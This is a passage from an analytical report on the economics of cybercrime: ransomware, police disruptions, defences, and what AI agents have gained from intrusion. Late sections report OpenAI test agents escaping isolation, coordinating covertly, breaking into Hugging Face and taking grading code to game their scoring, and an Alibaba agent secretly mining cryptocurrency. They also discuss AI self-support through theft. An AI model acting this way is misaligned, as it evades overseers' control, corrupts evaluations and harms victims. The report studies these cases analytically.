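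Many of Conti's staff had to turn their own pay into ordinary money, so they supplied identities as well as labour. Addresses in the leak sent $4.3 million to the exchange Gemini and $2.9 million to Binance, both of which check customers' identities. A group with no employees would have to find someone else to convert its money, such as an over-the-counter broker.

Criminals also have to trust the people whose identities they rent or whom they hire for physical tasks. The person whose name is on an account can empty it, and a hired helper with a copied hard drive can sell it to someone else. Criminals can limit the damage by giving each stranger only a small job, but then they have to recruit and supervise more people.

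Trust is the hardest of the four to buy. In 2020 the ransomware group REvil deposited about $1 million in bitcoin with a criminal forum to show potential affiliates that it could pay them. A newcomer with enough money could do the same without years of honest dealing. But a deposit protects partners only up to the amount deposited, and $1 million would have done little to stop AlphV from keeping an extra $17.6 million.

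## How much do police and defenders hold back?

Police can rarely arrest the people who run ransomware groups, because many of them live in Russia. Police have a better chance of seizing the groups' servers and money, and of damaging the trust the groups depend on. In the yield formula, arrests and seized money add to L, the criminal's expected losses. Seized servers add to the running costs, C, and reduce the number of attempts while the group rebuilds. Sanctions and a damaged reputation can lower r, the realised share, by making victims less able or less willing to pay.

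### What happened to LockBit

In February 2024, an international police operation took over LockBit's systems. According to Gray and colleagues, the seizures included 34 servers, 14,000 accounts, 200 cryptocurrency accounts and 1,000 decryption keys. Police also arrested two affiliates. The National Crime Agency (NCA), the British force that led the operation, redesigned LockBit's leak site and spent a week publishing the group's secrets on it. In May, Britain, the United States and Australia sanctioned LockBit's leader, Dmitry Khoroshev, who had offered $10 million to anyone who could identify him.

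| Measure | Before the operation | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates | 194 | 69 by May 2024 |
| Average monthly attacks in Britain | not published | down 73% by May 2024 |
| Payments to LockBit | not published | down 79% in the second half of 2024 |
| Affiliates who received a ransom, out of those who prepared attacks | 80 of 148 (54%) in about 20 months | 10 of 54 (19%) in about four months |

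The first two results come from the National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* (2024). TechRepublic's *Ransomware Payments Decreased by 35% in 2024* reports Chainalysis's estimate of the fall in payments. The fall in affiliates is probably exaggerated, because the initial count of 194 includes 46 people who had never prepared an attack.

The last row combines the NCA's figures with those from the later leak of LockBit's database. Gray and colleagues describe a steeper fall, from 54% to 11.5%, but their second figure is the share of targeted companies that paid, so it isn't comparable with the first. Even 19% may overstate the decline, since the later affiliates had much less time to collect a ransom.

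LockBit had a new site running within days, though it padded the site's victim list with old victims and other groups' attacks. It later recovered somewhat, but *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026) reports that the group named fewer victims in each quarter of 2026 and had dropped out of the ten most active groups by the third quarter. Researchers cited in *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) say affiliates who had moved to rival groups may have seen no reason to return.

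It is hard to tell how much of the damage came from losing the servers and how much from the humiliation, because both happened in the same week. The sanctions can't explain the figures in the first two rows of the table, because the NCA published them on the day it announced the sanctions.

### Arrests, sanctions and recovered money

Other cases better show what each measure does alone. *What To Do Against Ransomware?*, by Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues, lists 29 actions against ransomware groups up to March 2024. In one, in June 2021, police arrested six people linked to CL0P who allegedly laundered its money. CL0P carried on and ran its huge MOVEit campaign two years later. Another group, Egregor, stopped after police arrested some of its affiliates and took down its site in the same month. Several experts interviewed for the study thought the effect of an arrest depends on how important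 the person is to the group.

Sanctions often came too late for anyone to measure their effect on the groups they targeted. Governments sanctioned people behind Conti six months to a year after the group had stopped using that name, and people behind Babuk more than a year after it had stopped naming victims. Late sanctions could still make it harder for the same people to start again. MacColl, Mott and Saiz Erausquin explain in *UK Sanctions Implementation and Strategy Taskforce* that Britain also uses sanctions to expose criminals' identities and make other criminals trust them less.

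The best-known recovery of a ransom followed the attack on Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States. In May 2021 the company paid 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million, to a group called DarkSide. A month later the FBI seized 63.7 of those bitcoin. It had obtained the private key to the address that held them, but didn't say how.

The FBI recovered 85% of the bitcoin that Colonial Pipeline paid in ransom, but bitcoin's price had fallen, so the recovered coins were worth only $2.3 million, about 52% of what Colonial had paid. They seem to have been the affiliate's share, so DarkSide's operators probably kept theirs. According to Meurs and colleagues, the group had already rebranded by then.

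A rise in bitcoin's price can also make a recovery look better than it was. Maastricht University paid CL0P about €200,000 in bitcoin in 2019, and Dutch police later froze about €40,000 of it. By 2022 those coins were worth about €500,000, so the university made a profit even though police had found only part of the ransom.

Recoveries like these have little effect on criminals' total income unless they become common. If all ransoms were the same size and police took back 85% of one ransom in every hundred, that income would fall by less than 1%.

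### Shutting down websites that sell attacks

The evidence on booters is better, because police have shut them down repeatedly and researchers can count DDoS attacks before and after. *Booting the Booters*, by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, studied attacks from 2014 to 2019. Booters often bounce traffic off badly configured servers to make a flood bigger. The paper used data from decoys that posed as such servers and recorded who was under attack, along with the running totals of attacks that many booters display to impress customers.

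They used a statistical model to estimate the expected number of attacks each week from the long-term trend and the time of year, then compared this with the actual number. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method for two later rounds of seizures, with data from two networks of decoys, a security company and the booters themselves.

| Action | Date | Fall in attacks | How long it lasted |
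|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its section for booters | October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Court sentences a man involved in the vDOS booter | December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down Webstresser | April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Court sentences an author of the Mirai botnet; other actions | October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 domains and announces three arrests | December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |
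| Police seize 49 domains | December 2022 | 20–40% | about 6 weeks |
| Police seize 13 more domains | May 2023 | no clear effect | – |

None of these effects lasted long. A 32% fall for ten weeks prevents about as many attacks as a complete stop for three weeks, or roughly 6% of a year's total. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) measured the December 2018 operation separately, using traffic from two internet providers and a major exchange point. It also found only a temporary reduction.

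The figures may overstate what police achieved. Collier and colleagues looked for periods with unusually few attacks and then matched them to events, so they could have credited police with some drops that happened by chance. Vu and colleagues warn that attacks often fall around Christmas anyway, and treat their estimate for December 2022 as an upper limit.

Still, some details suggest that police action had an effect. Attacks on American and German targets fell after the Webstresser takedown, but attacks did not change significantly in Russia, where users had less to fear from Western police. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, apparently in revenge against the Dutch police who had led the operation.

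Police seized 48 booters in December 2022, and 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. The other 23 never returned, and one operator soon advertised for freelance programming work. The returning booters' new addresses attracted 80–90% fewer visits than their old ones, but the number of attacks recovered within about six weeks, evidently because customers had gone elsewhere. The two largest booters, which reported more than half of all attacks, had survived.

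Two of the cheapest measures did surprisingly well. The longest effect in the table followed a phone call between an FBI agent and the owner of HackForums, who then closed the forum's booter section. In late 2017 the NCA began buying Google ads to warn people in Britain who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. The ads cost a few thousand pounds. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months, while attacks on American targets kept rising. Growth resumed soon after the campaign ended.

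### Does ransomware recover in the same way?

LockBit's long decline suggests that ransomware groups may find it harder than booters to recover from police action, perhaps because ransomware groups need more trust. But in *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, Smeets, MacColl and colleagues distinguish an intervention's effect on one group from its effect on the whole criminal trade, and LockBit is evidence only of the first.

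Meurs and colleagues looked at 17 cases in which police or others acted against a group that was still active. Eight groups continued, seven stopped and two changed their names. The groups that continued usually claimed fewer victims afterwards.

These results are encouraging, but ransomware groups often don't last long even when police leave them alone. The study cites an estimate that the average strain survived only 70 days in 2022. Police also tend to choose groups with many victims, and a group at its peak is likely to shrink anyway. Even if a group stops because of the police, its affiliates can join another.

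Ransomware groups claimed 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026, the most on record, according to Check Point figures that Pogorelec reports. The number of active groups rose to 117 from 91 in the previous quarter, and 42 of them were new. The ten largest groups claimed 71% of victims in the first quarter and 49% in the third.

Attacking one group at a time achieves less in such a market. The largest, Qilin, claimed 366 victims, or 13% of the total. If police destroyed it and all its affiliates retired, the remaining groups would still claim about 2,460 victims a quarter. The 107 groups outside the top ten claimed about 13 each on average, so police would have to eliminate roughly 27 of them to have the same effect.

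Smaller groups may be easier to catch, though. TRM Labs' *New Disruption Opportunities in the Evolving Ransomware Ecosystem* argues that the market's split into smaller groups has brought in more people who live in countries that extradite suspects. The firm has a commercial interest in saying this, but some recent arrests fit the claim. In autumn 2026, Spanish and German authorities dismantled KillSec and arrested three people, including a 16-year-old suspected of running it.

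The effect of police action on ransomware income may have lasted longer than its effect on attacks. The Record's *Ransomware payments drop for first time in years following law enforcement disruptions* reports that almost all of the fall in payments in 2024 came in the second half of the year, after LockBit's humiliation and AlphV's disappearance. Payments have stayed well below their 2023 level, but attacks soon picked up again. *Worldwide Ransomware 2024*, from ODNI, the office that coordinates US intelligence agencies, credits police with slowing the growth in reported attacks from 77% in 2023 to 15% in 2024. The number of victims named on leak sites then rose by 50% in 2025. Police deserve only some of the credit for the lower income, because victims had other reasons to stop paying.

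### Why are arrests so rare?

Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of its citizens, and Russian police seldom pursue criminals whose victims are abroad. Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0* calls this "controlled impunity". The authorities arrest some cybercriminals but tolerate many others, some of whom protect themselves with bribes, political connections or favours to the state. In January 2022, Russia arrested members of REvil after pressure from the United States. A month later it invaded Ukraine, and most of its cooperation with the United States on cybercrime ended.

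A safe haven reduces L, which we can write as

**L = (chance of arrest × cost of being arrested) + (chance of seizure × amount seized)**

As an invented example, suppose a criminal makes $150,000 a year and would give up $2 million to avoid prison. If the chance of arrest is 10% a year, the expected cost is $200,000, and the crime isn't worth committing. If the chance is 0.5%, the expected cost is only $10,000. The same person could therefore reasonably choose crime in a country where arrests are rare and a legal job in one where they are more common.

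The haven protects the criminal better than it protects the business. LockBit's leader remained free in Russia, but police could still seize servers elsewhere, and exchanges abroad can freeze money. A wanted criminal also can't travel safely. Volkov, an access broker, was arrested in Rome. Protection can cost money, which adds to C, and it may not last. Recorded Future reports that selective arrests have made criminals trust one another less and led some ransomware groups to check new affiliates more carefully.

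### Backups, detection and delay

Defenders can hold back intruders without knowing who they are or where they live. The Dutch ransomware victims with backups were far less likely to pay, and intruders know this. In a Sophos survey published in 2024, 94% of organisations hit by ransomware said the attackers had tried to compromise their backups, and 57% of those attempts succeeded. Among victims whose data the criminals had encrypted, 67% of those with compromised backups paid, compared with 36% of those whose backups survived. Backups therefore work best when an intruder who controls the rest of the network can't alter them.

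Faster detection reduces the chance that an intruder finishes the job. If the chance of discovery is the same every day, then

**chance of finishing in time = 2^(−T ÷ m)**

where T is how long the intruder needs and m is the median time to detection. An intruder who needs seven days against a median of 14 succeeds 71% of the time. If defenders cut the median to two days, the success rate falls to 9%. But if the intruder then learns to finish in six hours, it rises to 92%.

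Intruders are getting faster. The security company CrowdStrike found that criminals took an average of 48 minutes in 2024 to move from the first computer they entered to another on the same network, and 29 minutes in 2025. A company that doesn't read its alerts until the next morning will be too late to stop the intruder from reaching a second computer, although the intruder usually still has to find and copy the valuable files.

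Limits on withdrawals give defenders more time by delaying when an intruder can move stolen money. In June 2016 a thief exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran on Ethereum, and took about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million. The fund's code made the thief wait about four weeks before moving the coins. Ethereum's developers used that time to prepare a change to the blockchain that returned the money to investors, and most users adopted it. The thief was left with much less valuable coins on a smaller version of the network, run by people who had rejected the change.

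Ethereum's users haven't agreed to reverse a theft since, but a delay can limit losses in other ways. The Binance thieves took about $315 million a minute. If the exchange had limited total withdrawals to $500 million an hour and staff had noticed within the hour, the thieves could have taken at most 8% of what they did. Such a limit would inconvenience honest customers, especially when prices are falling and many want to withdraw at once. It works only if the intruder can't change it, so the system that enforces it has to be separate from the one that approves withdrawals.

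### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Defenders can also prevent break-ins by fixing the flaws that intruders use. AI has made those flaws much easier to find. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) report in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that a model from the AI company Anthropic found 22 security flaws in the web browser Firefox in two weeks. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, later credited a stronger model, Mythos Preview, with finding 271 flaws fixed in a single version, 180 of them serious.

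Pesoli and colleagues argue that the main constraint is now the work that follows. Somebody has to check that a reported flaw is real, work out how serious it is, write a fix, make sure the fix doesn't break anything and send it to users. They give the cost of finding a flaw as

**cost per genuine flaw = (cost of producing reports + cost of checking them) ÷ number of genuine flaws**

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 reports of software flaws at $2 each, an engineer spends an hour checking each one at $100 an hour, and 10% are genuine. Each genuine flaw then costs $1,020 to find, including $20 for the AI. If a better system raises the genuine share to 50%, the cost falls to $204. But there are now 500 flaws to fix instead of 100, and a team that can fix 50 a week needs ten weeks instead of two.

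The argument is convincing for software that a few volunteers maintain, like curl, whose maintainers were already struggling with worthless reports. It is less convincing for a well-funded company. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws from all sources in April 2026, so its capacity to repair them was evidently not fixed. Pesoli and colleagues acknowledge that AI can also help write and test the fixes, but they expect human review to remain scarce.

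A published fix protects only people who have installed it, and it can help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. Mandiant found that the average time between the release of a fix and the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018–2019 to five days in 2023. AI tools that can turn a fix into a working attack have probably shortened that time since.

Many organisations take weeks to fix flaws that attackers can exploit within days. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches looked at flaws in devices such as firewalls, which sit between a company's network and the Internet. Companies fully fixed only about 54% of these flaws within the year, and took a median of 32 days. Mandiant found that attackers took five days to start exploiting a flaw, which suggests that a typical device stayed open to attack for almost four weeks after criminals knew how to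 get in. Faster patching would close much of that gap, but it can't stop attacks that begin before a fix exists. Attackers used 97 of the 138 exploited flaws that Mandiant studied for 2023 before a fix was available.

Even perfect software would leave intruders with other ways in. In figures that Pesoli and colleagues cite, intruders first got in through software flaws in 20% of the breaches in Verizon's report and in 33% of Mandiant's 2024 cases with a known cause. In many of the rest, they used stolen passwords or deceptive emails.

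AI-assisted repair is likely to help some defenders much more than others. Firefox usually updates itself, so a fix can reach most users within days. A hospital may have to take its firewall offline to update it. If the manufacturer no longer supports that model, the hospital will have to buy a new one.

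## What have AI systems gained from intrusion so far?

Intruders can use the same kind of AI that found the flaws in Firefox. Many now run AI agents, which are models that operate a computer by entering a command, reading the result and choosing the next command without waiting for a person. News reports tend to focus on how much an agent broke into, but its operator often gains much less than that suggests, and sometimes nothing.

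### JADEPUFFER

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what the security company Sysdig considers the first ransomware attack that an AI model carried out from start to finish. The agent entered a server through an old flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI applications. It searched the server for passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and keys to AI services. It then attacked a second server, encrypted all 1,342 configuration records in one system, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. When one login failed, the agent found the cause and fixed it in 31 seconds, which Clark takes as evidence that no person was typing.

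The attack was much less impressive as a way to make money. The agent generated a random encryption key, displayed it once and never saved it, so the victim couldn't have recovered the records by paying. It then deleted whole databases. According to a comment in its code, the agent had already copied the data to another server, but Clark could not confirm that.

The Bitcoin address in the note is a standard example from Bitcoin's documentation and appears many times in AI training data. It is also a working address that has received about 46 bitcoin over the years, and whoever controls it moves each deposit out immediately. Clark can't tell whether the AI recalled the address or the operator supplied it. If the AI recalled it, any ransom would have gone to a stranger. If the operator supplied it, the operator could still have collected from a victim who paid without asking for proof that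 the key worked.

The passwords from the first server may have been worthless too. Clark mentions text planted for the agent to read and files captured inside a "jail", so the server was probably a decoy.

In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026), Aaron Walton of the security company Expel objects that a person still directed the AI. He thought this person seemed unskilled, because they hadn't kept the key or provided their own Bitcoin address. Clark's evidence leaves the second mistake in doubt. But Sysdig also refers to an operator behind the agent, and Clark couldn't trace the administrator's password that the agent used on the second server, so the operator may have supplied it.

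Whoever was to blame, the known mistake was in the part of the attack meant to bring in money, and an operator could easily correct it by telling the agent to save the key. JADEPUFFER is therefore weak evidence that AI agents can't run profitable ransomware, though it does show that an agent can succeed at nearly every technical step and still have no key to sell.

Less than three weeks later, Clark (2026) reported in *JADEPUFFER evolves* that the operator had returned with ransomware built to destroy AI models. A company might pay a great deal to recover a model it can't easily recreate, but only if the attacker can restore it.

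### Cheap attacks and unpaid ransoms

The AI usage needed to run a ransomware attack can cost less than a dollar. In 2025, researchers at New York University built a prototype called Ransomware 3.0, which contains instructions for an AI model instead of ready-made attack code. The model writes new code for each machine, looks for valuable files, copies or encrypts them, and writes a ransom note. The researchers tested it in simulations of a personal computer, a company server and an industrial control system. A complete run used about 23,000 tokens, which would cost around $0.70 at commercial prices.

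The security company ESET found a copy of the prototype online and announced it as the first AI-powered ransomware, before learning that it was a university experiment. The researchers weren't extorting anyone, so the prototype earned nothing.

The AI for one run of the prototype costs 70 cents, about a thousandth of the average asking price for access to an organisation's network in 2025. A criminal who bought access to 100 networks at that price and ran the prototype on each would spend $67,100 on access and $70 on AI, so cheaper AI would barely reduce the total. Replacing the affiliate, who commonly keeps 80% of a ransom, would save much more, but the prototype doesn't do the affiliate's work of negotiating and collecting payment.

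In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude helped with the break-ins, read victims' financial records to suggest how much to demand, and drafted the ransom notes. Demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000.

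Anthropic didn't report that any victim had paid. If a quarter of the victims had, roughly the rate in Coveware's cases at the time, the criminal would have received about four ransoms. Four full payments would have totaled between $300,000 and a little over $2 million, though criminals often settle for much less than they first demand.

In December 2025, the research organisation SaferAI published estimates of how AI changes the danger from several kinds of cyberattack. It broke each attack down into the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success and the harm they do, then asked experts how AI at different skill levels would affect each part. The experts thought the size of a ransom depends more on the victim than on the attacker. In the yield formula, AI would mostly raise the number of attempts (N) and the chance of success (p), with less effect on the face value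 of each success (V).

The estimates fit what is known about ransom pricing, which depends heavily on insurance and the cost of downtime. But attackers can choose their victims, as the Silent Ransom group did with law firms. An AI system that reads stolen documents quickly could look for similar victims, or find a victim's insurance policy before bargaining starts. V could then rise even if no victim became willing to pay more.

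### Tests on smart contracts

Smart contracts offer an intruder a shorter route to money. They are programs on a blockchain that hold cryptocurrency and pay it out under fixed rules. The DAO, the investment fund robbed in 2016, was one. A flaw in the rules can let a stranger withdraw the money, so the break-in and the theft are the same step, and the thief doesn't need the victim to agree to anything.

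Smart contracts are also convenient for testing AI agents. Researchers can copy a public blockchain as it stood on a particular day, let an agent attack the copy and measure how much cryptocurrency the agent ends up with. The takings are simulated, so nobody loses anything.

In July 2025, Arthur Gervais and Liyi Zhou tested an AI agent called A1 on 36 real smart contracts with known flaws. It produced working attacks on 26 of them. In simulation, the attacks took $9.33 million, but $8.59 million of that came from a single contract. The other 25 averaged about $30,000 each. Each attempt cost between $0.01 and $3.59 in AI use.

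In a larger study that Anthropic published in December 2025, researchers tried ten AI models on 405 contracts that thieves had exploited between 2020 and 2025. They also tested two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, on recent contracts with no known flaws.

| Contracts tested | Number | Successful attacks | Simulated takings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All those that thieves had exploited | 405 | 207 | $550.1 million |
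| Those that thieves exploited after March 2025 | 34 | 19 | $4.6 million |
| Recent contracts with no known flaws | 2,849 | 2 | $3,694 |

The $550.1 million is less than a tenth of the $6.3 billion that hackers took from Binance in October 2026, and it still greatly overstates what the models could have stolen. The models may have read about many of the thefts in training. The second row avoids that problem by using only thefts from after their training data ended. But both rows include only contracts that thieves had already robbed, and a thief looking for new targets doesn't know in advance which contracts are worth robbing.

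The last row is the best guide to new earnings. Running GPT-5 cost an average of $1.22 per contract, or $3,476 for all 2,849. Simulated revenue exceeded that by $218, a margin of about 6% before paying the person who runs the search or the broker who buys the coins. The researchers didn't attack the real contracts, so they earned nothing.

The cost of finding each working attack is

**cost per working attack = cost per contract searched ÷ share of searches that succeed**

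In Anthropic's test, searching cost an average of $1,738 for each vulnerable contract found, just below the average takings of $1,847. Gervais and Zhou calculated that an attacker would need to take about $6,000 per attack to break even if one contract in a thousand had a flaw. That is roughly the search cost per successful attack if each search costs $3.59 and the agent can exploit 60% of the flawed contracts.

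They also calculated that defenders would need ten times as much, $60,000, assuming a defender would receive only a tenth of the money at risk as a reward. That assumption fits an outsider hunting for bounties. But people with money in a contract could lose all of it, so a search that a bounty hunter would skip may still be worth paying for.

The surplus of $218 could easily have been larger or smaller. One of the two flawed contracts had held more money a few months earlier, when the same attack could have taken about $19,000. A real thief exploited the other contract four days after the AI found its flaw. When the surplus is this small, a delay of a few days can turn it into a loss.

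AI is also getting cheaper to use for this work. Anthropic found that its models needed about 70% fewer tokens for a successful attack than they had roughly six months earlier. If the cost of the whole search fell by the same proportion, to about $1,040, the surplus would rise to $2,650. But rival thieves and the contracts' owners could then search more cheaply too, and only one thief can empty a given contract.

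Newer tests have produced mixed results. In February 2026, OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm published EVMbench, which uses flaws that professional reviewers had found in contracts. GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 72% of them, compared with 32% for GPT-5, which had come out about six months earlier. The following month, *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) tested several agents on 22 thefts that happened after the models were released. The agents found up to 65% of the flaws, but none of their 110 attempts to carry out an attack succeeded.

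That is a surprisingly poor result compared with Anthropic's 19 successes out of 34. Differences in the agents' tools and the contracts' difficulty may explain some of the gap. An agent's score on familiar flaws evidently doesn't establish how much it could steal by exploiting new ones.

### ARTEX and the attacks of late 2026

Many of the real attacks by AI agents in late 2026 used ARTEX, free software that a Chinese developer released that summer for authorised security testing. The operator connects ARTEX to an AI model and describes a goal in ordinary language, and the model works out the commands. The developer withdrew ARTEX in October, but others had already copied it.

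The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert dated 13 November, says that criminals and other attackers had been using the software since at least August. Some reached a privileged account less than three hours after choosing a target. In attacks on South Korean financial institutions, they copied personal information on about 67,000 people. The FBI calls these attacks financially motivated, but the alert doesn't say what the attackers earned from them.

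The other campaign the alert singles out used the software company ConnectWise to reach its customers. According to the bureau's own copy of the alert, the attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customer accounts. In the version that JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprinted six days later, it led to "attempted sign-ins" at those accounts. If the second wording is right, the attackers may have got into far fewer than 2,250 accounts, or none.

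The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (5 December 2026) reports that AI-enabled campaigns have targeted government and law enforcement, among other sectors, since at least October. It describes AI speeding up attacks "from reconnaissance through data exfiltration", the stage at which attackers copy the data out. A criminal who wants money would still have to negotiate a payment or sell the data.

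Access is easier to document. *Agentic Attacks* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes one operator whose agents tried to break into more than a dozen organisations between late October and mid-November. In one successful attack, the agents copied private code, collected passwords and keys, and took full administrative control of a group of servers. They made little effort to hide, and even put "pentest" (short for penetration test, an authorised break-in) in the names of accounts and programs they created.

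The operator hid the traffic's origin by sending almost every request through a different residential or Internet provider's address, and the agents used more than 220 addresses against a single target. Residential proxy services, some of which sell the use of hijacked devices, can therefore earn money from AI-run attacks even if the attackers earn none.

McCarthy and Ramati work for Wiz, which sells protection against such attacks. They report "explosive growth" in successful attacks, with 20 related incidents disclosed in about three weeks. They also warn against combining the incidents into one campaign, because many unrelated people use ARTEX.

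### Stolen keys that paid for more searching

Amazon found a clearer gain when it ran decoy AI services during October and early November 2026. Some ARTEX agents used the decoys as if they were real. According to Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, their requests included the agents' operating memory, so Amazon could read what the agents were trying to do and what they thought they had found.

*AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (Digital Matters, 2026) describes two of the campaigns. In one, agents searched for poorly protected programs where companies keep their keys to paid AI services, tested the keys, and added the working ones to a shared pool. Amazon, quoted in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026), calls this "a self-sustaining operation" because the stolen keys provided the AI access used to find more keys.

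The agents graded their finds by usefulness. A lead was level 1, a working key was level 2, and a measurable payoff, such as a spendable balance, was level 3. They considered keys that had been public for more than 30 days of little value. The operators, or their software, evidently tracked access separately from what it yielded.

A thief who wants to use AI can use a stolen API key directly instead of selling it. This may not save much money, though, because criminal resellers can be cheap. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a reseller on the criminal market offered one of the GLM models for $0.053 per million input tokens, compared with $1.12 from the official service. At that rate, a thief would pay the reseller about $47 for usage that officially costs $1,000. Anyone can download and run GLM, so the comparison doesn't apply to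 models that only their makers can run. Some cheap resellers may also depend on stolen keys.

In the second campaign, the operators used deepfakes, AI-generated video of a person's face, to try to get past identity checks at two cryptocurrency exchanges. The company that ran the checks rejected the deepfake in every attempt that Amazon recorded. These few failures don't show that identity checks will work in general, but they suggest that an agent that is good at stealing keys may still be bad at opening an account.

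A break-in can yield less than its scale suggests. In one earlier case, Moses reports, a Russian-speaking criminal used commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. If each led to a network that the criminal could sell at the 2026 average asking price of $439, the total would be about $263,000, though selling 600 at once in a crowded market would be difficult.

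Sysdig studied a November 2025 break-in to an Amazon cloud account in which the intruder had help from AI. The intruder gained access to paid AI models and started a server with eight GPUs. The server ran for only about five minutes, which at $33 an hour comes to less than $3 of machine time.

People have made far more money using AI to deceive others than any of these agents has been shown to make by breaking into systems. FaceStealer, the AI-assisted video-call scheme, took more than $400 million. But people ran it, and North Korea already had launderers to handle the proceeds.

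### What criminals were saying about AI

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, published in March 2026, found little sign that criminals had used AI to automate their attacks or that beginners had gained serious hacking skills from it. It examined almost 98,000 discussions of AI on criminal forums, from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to the end of 2025. If AI had already made hacking much more profitable, criminals would probably have discussed it there. People who could already program sometimes found AI coding tools helpful. Changes were clearer in work that was already repetitive, such as running fake social media accounts.

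This is good evidence against claims that AI had transformed ordinary cybercrime by 2025. It is weaker evidence about skilled groups, who have reasons not to discuss their methods on a forum. It also covers only the period before ARTEX existed.

The security company Bitsight looked at 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026. Pogorelec reports that discussion of AI grew by 45% over the period. One seller offered a hacking agent, MONST3R-AI, that runs on stolen keys. The seller claimed that it had made 1,072 findings on 199 machines, but Bitsight couldn't verify the number. Making money from a security flaw also takes several more steps after finding it.

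Mentions of ransomware fell by 49% on the same forums, yet ransomware groups named more victims in the third quarter of 2026 than in any earlier quarter. Bitsight suggests that forum closures and moves to private channels explain part of the drop in mentions. Since talk about ransomware fell without a fall in its use, a rise in talk about AI may not mean a matching rise in its use. For the same reason, the lack of discussion in the March study can't rule out activity elsewhere.

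### How current is the evidence?

Much of the most careful evidence comes from models that are now well behind the best.

| Evidence | Period | AI involved |
|---|---|---|
| A1 smart-contract tests | First half of 2025 | Six models, including OpenAI's o3-pro |
| Anthropic's extortion case | Mid-2025 | Claude |
| Ransomware 3.0 | Mid-2025 | Models that anyone can download |
| Anthropic's smart-contract tests | Late 2025 | Ten models, the best being Claude Opus 4.5 |
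| SaferAI's expert estimates | Late 2025 | Forecasts for several levels of skill |
| *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* | To the end of 2025 | Whatever forum members used |
| EVMbench | Early 2026 | Models up to GPT-5.3-Codex |
| JADEPUFFER | Mid-2026 | Unknown |
| ARTEX attacks | August to December 2026 | Mostly DeepSeek Flash models |

The results in every row down to EVMbench predate the strongest current models, so the success rates are probably too low, and the running costs too high, to reflect what an AI system could do now. The $218 surplus in particular could be very different with a better model, although contract owners can use better models too.

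The ARTEX attacks are recent, but they don't show what the strongest models can do either. The FBI found that attackers mostly chose DeepSeek's Flash models because they were cheap, were fairly capable and would help with anything presented as a security test. Criminals seem to have got deep into other people's networks with AI that was only fairly capable. A stronger model wouldn't necessarily bring in proportionately more money, since a better break-in doesn't make a victim more willing to pay.

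### When nobody asked for a break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No criminal was directing them, and OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a message board they weren't supposed to have, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

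The agents gained access and information. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's research computers and retrieved private grading code. None of this was worth much to a thief who wanted money, but the scoring rules were valuable to an agent trying to do well in a test, and it could use them directly, without a buyer.

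The number of agents also matters. Conti had to recruit and pay dozens of people to do that much work, and many of them left. The agents at Hugging Face needed no wages, though OpenAI paid for the computers they ran on.

*Let It Flow*, a December 2025 paper by researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, describes an agent called ROME that was trained by attempting tasks and being rewarded for success. One morning, Alibaba's cloud firewall reported suspicious traffic from the training servers. The researchers matched the times of the alerts to the training records and traced the traffic to commands ROME had issued. ROME had opened a concealed connection to an outside computer and used GPUs meant for training to mine cryptocurrency, though no instruction had mentioned either.

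The researchers attribute this behaviour to the training process, and the matching times support that explanation. But they don't report which coin the agent mined, how much it earned or who controlled the wallet. The agent also didn't have to break into the GPUs, because the researchers had already given it access for another purpose. The episode is therefore better evidence that an agent can start mining unprompted than that it can acquire money.

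## Could an AI system support itself by intrusion alone?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on computers OpenAI paid for, and ROME mined on GPUs that researchers had given it for another job. To support itself, an AI system would have to cover its own costs, and keep doing so after the people who started it lost interest or tried to switch it off. A small system could probably manage this for a while by stealing cryptocurrency. Growing large would be much harder, mainly because the system would have to keep renting computers from companies that may ask who it is.

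Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, use the title term for an AI system that can support itself. They expect one before long, but found little evidence that the agents of early 2026 could cover their own costs for extended periods. The agent would have to earn money, keep it, turn it into computing power and stay running. It would also need a copy of the AI model it runs on. Anyone can download an open model such as Kimi K2, but a system built on a company's private model would first have to steal a copy.

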